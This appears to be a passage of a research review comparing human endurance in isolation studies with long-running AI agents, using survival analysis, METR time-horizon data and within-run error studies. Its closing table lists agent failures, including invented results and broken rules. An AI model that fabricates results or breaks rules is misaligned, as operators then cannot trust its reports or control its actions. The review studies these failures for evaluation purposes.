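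"Isolation" covers several conditions that can each affect people, including solitude, confinement, monotonous surroundings, lost sleep and danger. Most studies combine these conditions.

| | Longest stay | Alone? | Confined? | Little to see or hear? | Sleep disrupted? | In danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in goggles at McGill | About 6 days | Mostly | Yes | Extremely little | Somewhat | No |
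| Soldiers in dark cubicles | 4 days | Yes | Yes | Extremely little | Somewhat | No |
| Mars-500 crew | 520 days | No, six men | Yes | Somewhat | For some | No |
| Antarctic winter crews | Up to about a year | No | In practice | Somewhat | Often | Yes |
| A person doing an agent's office job | Weeks or months | Yes | No | Somewhat | No | No |

No other row in the table matches the last one, so a finding from a polar station, for example, may be due to darkness or danger rather than loneliness.

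### The McGill experiments

In 1951 the psychologist Donald Hebb of McGill University obtained a grant from Canada's Defence Research Board, according to Scientific American's *The Modern Condition*. A review chapter in *Manipulation of Human Behaviour* traces the work to concern about brainwashing and about how monotony affects people keeping long watches, whose lapses Mackworth had already measured.

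Bexton, Heron and Scott, working in Hebb's laboratory, published results on perceptual isolation in 1954. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes in detail an almost identical procedure. Each student lay on a bed in a small, lit cubicle, wearing cotton gloves, cardboard cuffs that reached past the fingertips, and a translucent mask that let in light but no shapes. The hum of fans and air conditioning masked other sounds. The students could speak to the experimenters through a microphone, and came to the cubicle door for meals. They earned $20 a day, and Doane asked people not to volunteer unless they intended to stay for the agreed three to six days.

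Doane lists 18 students from the earlier experiments, who stayed between 30 and 135 hours, with a median of 75. The list includes only students who could say when their hallucinations began, so it may omit some who left sooner.

Most students slept at first and then grew restless, according to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*. They whistled, sang and talked to themselves. Some tried to think about their studies but could not concentrate, and their mental arithmetic became much worse. *The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) also reported childish emotional responses.

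The hallucinations ranged from simple dots to a procession of squirrels carrying sacks. Of the 29 students in the earlier experiments, 18 clearly had them and four were confident that they had not. The other seven could not say when the hallucinations began or whether they had been awake. People could also hallucinate in company. Doane had four other people wear the mask while they walked about, chatted and listened to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, and one of the two first did so during a walk outdoors.

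Later experiments did not always find such strong effects. Lawes, in *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, divided the published results into two groups, one of which showed marked disturbances. Expectations may explain part of the difference. Orne (1966), in *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate*, argues that participants try to work out what an experimenter hopes to find and then help to produce it.

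Orne and a colleague tested this by leaving people for four hours in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and an optional adding task. Ten of them first had a health screening, signed a legal release form and received a "panic button" for emergencies. The experimenters also asked them to report anything strange they saw or smelled. A control group spent four hours in the same room without these warnings. Afterwards the two groups differed significantly on the kinds of tests that had seemed to show the effects of sensory deprivation.

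Orne's experiment suggests that a consent form full of warnings could make participants in a human baseline report more distress than the task causes. Orne didn't conclude that real deprivation is harmless, and an experiment lasting four hours in a lit room can't explain everything that happened to students over several days.

### Soldiers alone in the dark

In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) reported a larger experiment for the US Army with a proper control group. They chose 176 soldiers at random from 401 volunteers and put each one alone in a dark, soundproof cubicle for up to four days. Another 176 volunteers served as controls and lived almost normally nearby. All the soldiers had passed medical and psychiatric screening. A monitor listened to the isolated soldiers over an intercom but did not converse with them.

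Sixty-five men (37%) asked to leave early. Ten did so on the first day, 17 on the second, 24 on the third and 14 on the fourth. These were 6%, 10%, 16% and 11% of the men still inside at the start of each day. The risk of leaving rose over the first three days and may then have fallen, although chance could explain part of the pattern. Most of these men complained of boredom and restlessness. Quite a few later tried to take back their request, so in people, as in AI agents, a first refusal to continue isn't always final.

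The isolated soldiers did worse than the control group on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, including a vigilance task in which they listened for sounds. Perhaps any sound was interesting after two days of silence. Testing usually began after 48 hours, by which time 27 men had asked to leave, so the scores come from those who tolerated isolation better.

Many of the soldiers had asked beforehand whether they could talk and describe their experiences, but most said little once inside. Some felt foolish holding a one-way conversation, and others didn't want to reveal too much. They reported their worry, anger and loneliness mainly in questionnaires after their release. An evaluator who compares an agent's messages with those of people working alone could therefore mistake the people's silence for calm.

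Myers and colleagues also checked whether outsiders could predict what isolation would be like. They asked 120 similar people to spend half an hour in a cubicle and then imagine staying for four days. They predicted the general drop in mood quite accurately, but of 23 specific areas, such as anger, hunger and worry, they were right about only five and flatly wrong about eight. This is a reason to be similarly suspicious of detailed guesses about how a person would cope alone with an agent's task.

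### Six men and 520 days

Mars-500 lasted much longer but was not solitary. From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in a sealed 550-cubic-metre facility in Moscow to simulate a journey to Mars. They worked five days a week on maintenance and experiments. For most of the mission, messages to and from mission control were delayed, as they would be on a real journey.

For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) recorded the crew's movements continuously and gave them weekly tests and questionnaires. Nobody left early, and there were no major behavioural emergencies. Activity fell steeply at first, declined more slowly through the middle and rose sharply at the end. Average sleep was about 7.4 hours a day and increased over time. The men rated their workload highest in the first quarter,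 so some of the fall in activity may have been because they had less to do.

The men differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. Basner and colleagues identify them only by letter. Both scores in this table run from 0 to 100. The self-presentation questionnaire, which the men completed before the mission, measures how much someone tries to make a favourable impression.

| Crew member | Self-presentation score | Average stress rating | Main disturbance |
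|---|---|---|---|
| a | 81 | 0.0 | Split his sleep between nights and daytime naps |
| b | 69 | 0.3 | Drifted into a cycle of about 25 hours |
| c | 56 | 21.5 | None |
| d | 56 | 1.1 | None |
| e | 25 | 31.1 | Reported symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks |
| f | 81 | 31.5 | Developed lasting insomnia and became less alert |

Stress ratings alone would not have revealed the problems of crew members a and b. For 20% of the mission, one or both of them were asleep while the other four were awake, or awake while the other four were asleep. Crew member e reported symptoms that amounted to mild depression in seven of 74 weeks and moderate depression in one. But he was by far the least concerned with making a good impression, so others may have felt just as bad without admitting it. Concern with appearances can't fully explain the differences in what they reported, because f cared as much about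 appearances as anyone and still reported high stress.

Only one of the six men, identified as f, did poorly on a three-minute reaction-time test that they took twice a week. He accounted for 64% of the crew's missed or very slow responses, and he slept the least, at 6.5 hours a day. The other five showed no such impairment over 17 months, although three of them had changes in sleep or mood.

The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with each other. The conflicts peaked around the simulated landing on Mars, when the crew was communicating with mission control more than usual. Extra contact during a demanding period may have caused more friction than the delayed replies did.

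Basner and colleagues found that most of the men's individual reactions appeared early and persisted, and suggest that much shorter studies could identify vulnerable people. However, the project's 105-day pilot found no change in stress levels or sleep patterns, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. A short study could still miss problems if its few participants happened to be resilient.

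### Feeling worse and performing worse

Poor sleep, headaches and low mood are common complaints in Antarctica. In one team, 95% had such symptoms during the winter, compared with about half in other seasons, according to *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine*. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* notes that winter crews also face monotony, confinement and little privacy, and may be unable to leave in an emergency. Darkness probably contributes too. *Sleep Quality Changes during Overwintering at the German Antarctic Stations* cites evidence that lack of natural light disturbs sleep and mood even in ordinary offices.

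Evidence of worse performance is much weaker. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* notes that several long simulations and Antarctic missions found no change in average scores on mental tests. Some people did get worse at tasks involving attention, memory or spatial ability, including some who had symptoms of depression or who were highly stressed and slept little.

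Practice makes such results hard to interpret. Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction*, repeatedly tested 32 people during simulated space missions of one or two weeks. The participants became faster without losing accuracy, but practice could have sped them up by more than isolation slowed them down. A comparison group that took the same tests while living normally would help separate the two effects.

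Small samples are another problem. *Exercise as potential countermeasure* describes a review of 32 studies of spaceflight and mental performance, which found no strong evidence for or against a decline. The median study had three participants, so most could have missed a substantial effect.

Lost sleep has clearer effects. When researchers restricted sleep during one- and two-week simulations, people became slower and less accurate on tests of sustained attention. Agents don't sleep, so a human baseline should record how long its participants slept. Otherwise an evaluator may blame the task for errors caused by tiredness.

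Standard tests may also miss the kind of mistake that matters most on a long job. *Neuropsychological considerations for long-duration deep spaceflight* recounts how the cosmonaut Yuri Romanenko forgot to attach his safety cord before a spacewalk in 1977, and a crewmate had to grab the cord and pull him back. One incident can't show that isolation caused the lapse. But the lapse resembles an agent's failure to follow up a delivery more than a slow reaction time does, and a three-minute laptop test would not have revealed it.

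### Does morale dip in the third quarter?

Research on isolated groups often mentions a "third-quarter" effect, in which morale falls after the midpoint of a stay and recovers near the end. Bechtel and Berning described it in 1990 for stays of a fixed length. One explanation is that people realise at the midpoint that half the stay remains. *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (2023) calls the third-quarter effect the dominant theory of how Antarctic work affects people psychologically.

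Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect in Mars-500. Average depression scores for the four quarters were 1.5, 1.4, 3.1 and 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The third quarter's average was the highest, but most of the rise came from crew member e alone, and the average barely fell in the final quarter. Tiredness peaked in the second quarter.

Some of the apparent evidence for the third-quarter effect fits it poorly. *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms* reports that in more than 70% of a group of Chinese sailors, symptoms rose during the first half of the voyage and fell during the second, and identifies this with the third-quarter effect. But this means that those sailors were already improving in the third quarter. The sailors also worked rotating shifts that did not follow a 24-hour day, which could have affected their mood.

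*The third-quarter phenomenon in Antarctic personnel* proposes a looser version, in which people often feel worse at some point in the second half of a stay and may not recover before the end. This version is more realistic but much easier to confirm by chance. If mood were unrelated to time, the worst quarter would be the third in about a quarter of stays and would fall in the second half in about half of them.

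The evidence is too mixed to predict when a person's morale will dip. *Human social isolation and stress*, a review of research in several settings, describes the effect as still controversial and mentions a suggestion that it occurs only when a stressful period has a fixed end. The radio agents expected to broadcast forever, so their run had no midpoint. A dip three-quarters of the way through an agent's run is therefore not a sign of human-like morale.

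### Longer periods alone

The early evidence on longer solitude came mainly from the memoirs of prisoners, explorers and shipwrecked sailors. According to the chapter in *Manipulation of Human Behaviour*, these writers often described experiences like hallucinations and a hunger for contact. But they are a small and unusual group, since they survived and thought their story worth telling. Sailors alone at sea also face storms and broken sleep. Cave studies have a similar problem, because caves remove daylight as well as company. *Expedition Cognition* (Mogilever, Zuccarelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews underground research for its relevance to spaceflight rather than to solitary office work.

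Laboratory stays have been shorter. John Zubek of the University of Manitoba isolated more than 500 people over 15 years, for up to two weeks at a time, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation. *Alone Again* (Raz, 2013) describes the intelligence community's support for such research in the 1950s. That support may help explain why researchers concentrated on sensory deprivation rather than on how people do ordinary work alone.

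Even the army's large experiment was selective. More than a quarter of the screened soldiers declined to volunteer, many because they feared they wouldn't last. If all the volunteers had gone into cubicles and 37% had left early, fewer than half of the original 551 men would have completed four days alone. People who volunteer for a solitary baseline study will probably tolerate solitude better than most.

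Severe breakdown seems rare among screened volunteers, but the evidence is much better for short stays than for long ones. In the army experiment, only one or two men still felt tense or apprehensive the day after their release. Mars-500 had no major emergencies, but zero cases among six men is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. One of the 12 participants in an earlier Moscow simulation left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. None of these studies provides a breakdown rate for people who spend months alone.

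No study appears to match months of solitary office work with almost no replies. Experiments that remove nearly all human contact last days or weeks, partly for ethical reasons, and usually give people little to do. Missions that last months have crews, schedules and controllers who eventually answer. The participants know that someone is watching and will probably step in if they get into serious trouble. An office worker whose emails go unanswered for three months can't count on that, but can go for a walk and sleep at home. The closest match in setting is Orne's experiment, in which people spent four hours in a lit room with a desk and an adding task.

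## Measuring decline in people and agents on the same scale

In the army experiment, the daily count of soldiers asking to leave their cubicles is easier to compare with an agent trial than any account of how the men felt, because an evaluator could record the same count for agents. The method for comparing them is survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. One such comparison of agents and people has already found that the risk of failure falls on longer tasks for both, and falls faster for people, but this is much weaker evidence about stamina than it seems.

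### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of runs that have not failed by time t. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of work, given no failure so far. The daily percentages of soldiers asking to leave were hazard rates, because each was a share of the men still inside. The survival curve for the same men fell to 71% by the end of the third day.

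Raw counts can mislead. Fewer men asked to leave on the fourth day than on the second, but the hazard, meaning the share of remaining men who asked to leave, was slightly higher.

Survival analysis can also use runs that ended before anything went wrong, which statisticians call censored. The human player in Vending-Bench went 67 simulated days without collapsing, but we don't know how much longer they would have lasted. Someone with a constant 4.4% chance of collapsing each day would still have a 5% chance of lasting that long. So at the usual 95% confidence level, this result doesn't rule out a player who would collapse within 16 days half the time.

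Before comparing hazards, an evaluator has to define failure in the same way for the agent and the person, such as "placed no orders for three days while stock was low", and decide whether to measure hazard per hour or per action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes 100 actions an hour, a person takes ten, and each has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake per action. The agent's hazard is almost 10% an hour and the person's is 1%, although they are equally reliable per action. A trial should report both measures, because hazard per hour matters to a shop's owner, while hazard per action is a better guide to how reliably each of them works.

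### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. The survival curve is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the hazard rate. Survival halves every 0.69/λ hours, as with a radioactive substance, and a worker who has lasted ten hours is no more or less likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied this model to data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had timed people on software and research tasks and then given the same tasks to agents. They summarised each agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) pointed out that this horizon would be a half-life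 if the hazard were constant. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model fitted the agents fairly well. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error.

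Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gave the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task duration doubles. Under a constant hazard, the rate halves every 1.5 hours, which leaves 0.4% at 12 hours. The human results were therefore even further from the model than Ord's article suggests.

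In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^κ)

When κ is 1, the hazard is constant. When κ is above 1 the hazard rises, as for a part that wears out, and when κ is below 1 it falls. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and for people. That consistency persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in February. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts κ at about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton's January estimates for the leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, so Ord's figure for people is more than a third below the lowest of Hamilton's estimates for those models.

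The table shows what these values would mean for three workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 (agents) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower κ raises the success rate on long tasks and reduces it on short ones. With the human value of κ and a horizon of 1.5 hours, the formula gives 22% success on 12-hour tasks, close to what METR observed.

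The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. METR uses the log-logistic formula instead of the Weibull, and it fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison. The two formulas nearly agree in the middle of the range, but for the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, the Weibull's estimate is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. When METR tested several curves on tasks left out of the fitting, the best one gave every agent the same slope. The data are apparently too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each agent reliably, so small differences in κ between models deserve little weight.

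None of these curves follows a run from beginning to end, which is a larger problem for anyone judging a long trial. The t in the formulas is the time a person needs for the whole task. A falling hazard here means that success drops less steeply between eight-hour and nine-hour tasks than between one-hour and two-hour tasks. It doesn't show that an agent is less likely to fail in its eighth hour of work than in its first.

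### Why a falling hazard need not mean a better worker

Even when researchers do follow runs from hour to hour, the hazard can fall without any worker improving. Suppose that half of 1,000 runs have a 50% chance of failing each hour, and the other half have a 5% chance. These chances never change. (The numbers are invented, and the counts rounded.)

| Hour | Fragile runs left | Sturdy runs left | Failures this hour | Pooled hazard |
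|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 275 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 250 | 475 | 149 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 451 | 85 | 14.8% |

The pooled hazard almost halves because the fragile runs fail first, leaving the sturdier ones. An evaluator who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

Ord warned in 2025 that this could explain the human curve, since METR's data combined people of different abilities. Each agent has its own curve, so differences in ability don't affect it in the same way, but the tasks behind it vary widely in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human data combine different people as well as different tasks,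 so they would probably give a lower κ than an agent's data even if people and agents failed in the same way.

Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. An agent's hazard per human minute would look close to zero in that range because of the tasks, not the agent's stamina. If timing errors also make some short tasks look too long and some long tasks too short, the survival curve flattens and the estimate of κ is too low.

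A rising hazard is stronger evidence of individual change than a falling one, because mixing workers whose individual hazards are constant can make the pooled hazard fall but not rise. The soldiers' hazard rose over the first three days, so unless chance produced the rise, at least some of the men became more likely to leave over time. The small drop on the fourth day might mean that those who remained were adapting, or only that the least tolerant had already left.

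Evaluators can run a test on agents that they can't run on people, because software can be copied. An evaluator could save the complete state of a run after its first hour and again after its twentieth, then start 50 copies from each point. If the copies from the later point fail more often over the next five hours, something in the run has made failure more likely. Comparing two points in the same run removes most of the sorting that affects a pooled hazard. The test requires a simulated job, because a real shop can't be returned to an earlier state, and the work after each point has to be about equally hard.

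### How METR timed people

METR's timings are among the most influential human data in AI evaluation. The participants were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. About four people typically attempted each task. The people and agents therefore had nearly the same information and tools, but the tasks were self-contained and nobody had to work on one for weeks.

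People failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of only the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Failed attempts have no completion time to average, but someone who gave up after six hours evidently needed more than six, so leaving such people out makes the task look shorter than it is.

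ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the agents' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. Failed attempts therefore affect claims like "this agent can do a ten-hour task" much more than they affect the trend. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest participants, which would make people seem to hold up better on long tasks than they really do.

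METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these estimates are more common among the longest tasks. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimated at ten hours could easily take three hours or thirty.

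There is also a dispute about how to interpret the failures. METR has played down its participants' success rates on the grounds that they had weak incentives to persist. They earned extra for speed or success, and a person who is stuck after five hours may sensibly give up. The opposing argument is that an imperfect measurement of people is still a better standard than a fixed 50% or 80%, which isn't based on what people achieve.

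The existing human data can't settle whether people or agents hold up better as tasks get longer. METR's fitted curves, taken at face value, imply that Claude Opus 4.5 would be more reliable than people on tasks of up to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people with better incentives had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, they would be more reliable than the model on tasks longer than 36 minutes. Neither number is believable as a forecast, but the large difference between them also makes the gap between a κ of 0.37 and one of 0.6 look less certain.

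### What the latest horizons do and do not measure

Agents' horizons are now too long for METR's original tasks to measure well. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 of eight hours or more. In the spring, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR also found that if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped to nine hours even though it had performed better, because the fitted curve would have become steeper. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

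Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The expanded task set includes much longer tasks whose human completion times are estimates.

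METR says that its time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A one-week horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can run a shop alone for a week. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, and would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of a radio presenter's or stock clerk's work is closer to those 1,000 problems than to one long task. An agent with a long horizon could still start repeating itself at problem 600, and METR's figures would not show it.

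Another way to compare people with agents is to give both more time and see how much each improves. The standard example is METR's RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research-engineering tasks from 2024. The agents of that time scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and were ahead at eight hours. That result is too old to show that people still have an advantage. On four of the RE-Bench tasks in METR's present set, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, succeeded in 86–100%.

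In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program with help from one of two AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Both groups had AI help, so the pilot doesn't provide a human baseline for an agent. Its measure, the hours needed to reach a given level, would still work equally well for a person and an agent, and unlike a pass rate it shows when progress slows.

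### Do errors become more frequent during a run?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how accuracy changed within individual runs. Nine models kept account balances, tracked a changing variable, edited a string of text step by step, or used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. A simulator checked every answer exactly. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

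The figures do not establish Mittal's conclusion that the hazard rises during a run. The agents rarely recovered after a first error, and in a task like bookkeeping one wrong balance makes the later ones wrong too. Accuracy therefore falls even if the risk of a new mistake stays the same. If an agent had a constant 5% chance per step of making a first error, and every step after that error was wrong, its average accuracy over a 30-step run would fall from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten. Measuring the hazard requires counting only first errors and dividing by the number of runs that were still correct. Human participants should be measured the same way, because someone who enters one wrong stock figure in the morning can work correctly from it all afternoon and still get wrong results.

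Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. In one version, agents worked through the same steps with a shortened history. Their success fell faster as tasks grew longer, so Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than context length. The result is good evidence that cutting an agent's history can do harm, but weaker evidence that a long history is harmless, because shortening it also removed some of the agent's earlier reasoning. These streaming tasks had at most 32 steps, too few to conclude much about an agent that has been running for a month.

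The models are also old. They include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and one model with about a billion parameters. On the chain of links, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two steps, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. The published rates are consistent with 15 attempts for each model and length. Given the models' age, these results are not a good reason to expect the same collapse from the models of late 2026.

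Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects that agents doing real work will succeed on 42% of eight-step tasks and 24% of 100-step tasks. But an agent that gets each step right 61% of the time would complete only 2% of eight-step tasks and almost no 100-step tasks. Mittal's figures probably average across models and tasks with very different reliabilities. If half had a reliability of 0.99 and half 0.23, the mean would still be 0.61, and average success would be 46% at eight steps and 18% at 100. The projections would then describe a mixture, like the fragile and sturdy runs above. They do not follow from the 0.61 average alone, and they do not predict how any particular agent will do.

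### Shorter replies: fatigue or fewer ideas?

An agent's output can also change before the agent fails at anything. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to six hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. The agents wrote code, ran experiments and tried to improve their scores. The researchers measured average response length in tokens as a rough indicator of how much the model was reasoning.

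| Model | Hours 0–2 | Hours 3–5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,008 | 555 | −45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 658 | 389 | −41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,138 | 696 | −38.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 337 | 214 | −36.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 586 | 390 | −33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 682 | 479 | −29.8% |

Performance declined in all six models, with three repeats of the full set, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke. These models are also much newer than Mittal's.

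The drop in average response length may not be comparable to the decline in drone operators' attention over the first three hours of a four-hour simulation. The averages pool responses from all the competitions, and an agent could stop early if it considered the work finished, so the later hours include only the competitions that were still going. Those may have involved more waiting for programs to run, with many short messages to check on them. The average could then fall even if no single run changed much. Following the same runs through both periods would show how much responses shortened within each run.

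Progress slowed at the same time. On average, the first experiment in a session produced 63% of the session's gain, and the first five produced 98%. Another possible explanation is that there is less to write about once the obvious improvements are in place. A person polishing a report also types less in the fifth hour than in the first, and that alone wouldn't show that they were exhausted.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues alternated two agents with different models. Each ran at most five experiments, then handed the shared files to the other, which started with an empty context window. The pairs' response length in hours 3–5 was 86.4% of its earlier level, compared with 60.7% for the same models working alone. The pairs also won medals in a larger share of competitions than their members did alone, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Medals were based on the human leaderboards.

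At least some of the slowdown came from the agent and not the task, because fresh agents could still find improvements. In a contest to predict volcanic eruptions, the score improved after five of six handovers, and the final error was 46.5% below the best result from a single agent. Li and colleagues selected that contest as an illustration, but the overall medal rates also kept rising after the second hour.

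This still doesn't show that the shorter replies were a sign of fatigue. Each handover both changed the model and emptied the context window, so the benefit could have come from the second model's different ideas. Responses may also have been longer after a handover because the new model was working out what the previous one had done. The shorter replies also seem to have hurt performance only modestly, since a drop of almost 40% in length went with a difference of only 6.4 points in medals, and some of that difference presumably came from having two models.

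One comparison suggests that longer sessions don't always lead to worse results. When GPT-5.6-sol went first and each agent worked until it stopped on its own, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 won medals in 77.3% of the competitions, compared with 70.7% when a handover was forced after five experiments. Without forced handovers, Kimi K3 had contributed to only 19 of the 75 competitions by the last 15 minutes, so GPT-5.6-sol mostly worked alone and without interruption. When Kimi K3 went first, the pair won medals in 66.7% of the competitions with forced handovers and 56.0% without them. The results seem to have depended more on which model had most of the time than on how often the context was reset.

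A cleaner experiment would take the files from the fifth hour of a run and continue from them with the same session, a new session of the same model, and a new session of a different model. If a new session of the same model does better than the old one, the accumulated history was holding the agent back, which is the nearest equivalent to fatigue. If only the different model does better, the first model could not find the remaining improvements. If none of them improves the score, there was probably little left to improve. The human version would compare a participant who carries on, the same participant after a night's sleep, and a new person who has only the logbook.

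## Deciding which failures are specific to machines

People and agents can decline at the same rate for different reasons, and an operator needs to know the reason to choose a remedy. A failure is machine-specific if agents show it and people under matched conditions do not, or show it far less often. Four questions help to decide:

1. Do people do the same thing under similar conditions, and how often?
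2. Does the same event trigger it?
3. Does the same remedy help, such as rest (or a context reset), feedback, reward or company?
4. Do people recover where agents do not?

How often people fail in the same way matters most, because the definition of a machine-specific failure depends on it. Triggers, remedies and recovery help show whether similar behaviour has a similar cause. For example, lone shopkeepers might stop ordering stock because they are bored, while agents might stop just as often because they have misread the rules and think the shop has closed. A day off might help the shopkeepers but would not help the agents.

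If a night's sleep helps a person and a context reset helps an agent, that is only weak evidence that they had the same problem. Sleep leaves a person's memory largely intact, whereas a reset removes everything the agent hasn't saved.

Calling a failure "machine-specific" can also be too broad. When one model fails and another copes in the same harness, as happened with the radio stations, the cause may be something in the first model's training, and other language models may not share it.

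### Verdicts on eleven failures

In this table, "untested" means that the trials in which agents failed this way included no people, or only one.

| Failure | Do people do it? | Same trigger? | Same remedy? | Do people recover better? | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed rare events | Yes, often | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Not machine-specific | Strong for people, weak for agents |
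| Falling activity | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not machine-specific | Moderate |
| Skipped checks | Yes, often | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Not machine-specific | Moderate |
| Acting on a false belief about a delivery | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Undecided | Weak |
| Escalating complaints | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Undecided | Weak |
| Quitting | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Not machine-specific | Moderate |
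| Invented results | Yes, but the rate is unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably more common in agents | Weak |
| Broken rules | Yes, but untested on the same tasks | Untested | Untested | Untested | Undecided | Moderate for agents, missing for people |
| Near-identical output for weeks | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Probably machine-specific | Weak |
| Lost tool-call format | Hardly possible | No | No | Yes | Machine-specific | Strong |
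| Confusion about being human | Not possible | No | No | Does not apply | Machine-specific | True by definition |

The clearest verdicts that a failure is machine-specific are among the least useful, because they cover failures a person has no way to commit. A person who clicks a button can't get the format of a tool call wrong, so this common failure is machine-specific because of the interface. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a classification of tool-use errors that includes invalid formatting, made-up function names and repeated calls. Mistaking oneself for a human is machine-specific because a person who thinks they are human is always right. A broader description of that failure, such as "reported a meeting that never took place", would allow a comparison with people, who also misremember events.

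There is good evidence that people miss rare events, but the triggers probably differ between people and agents. People get worse at detecting events the longer they watch, while the agents in SentinelBench may have failed more on longer waits because they made more checks. There is little research on how rarity affects agents. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) varied a tool's failure rate from one call in five to one in 10,000, but measured how much three small models wrote about the failures, not whether they detected them.

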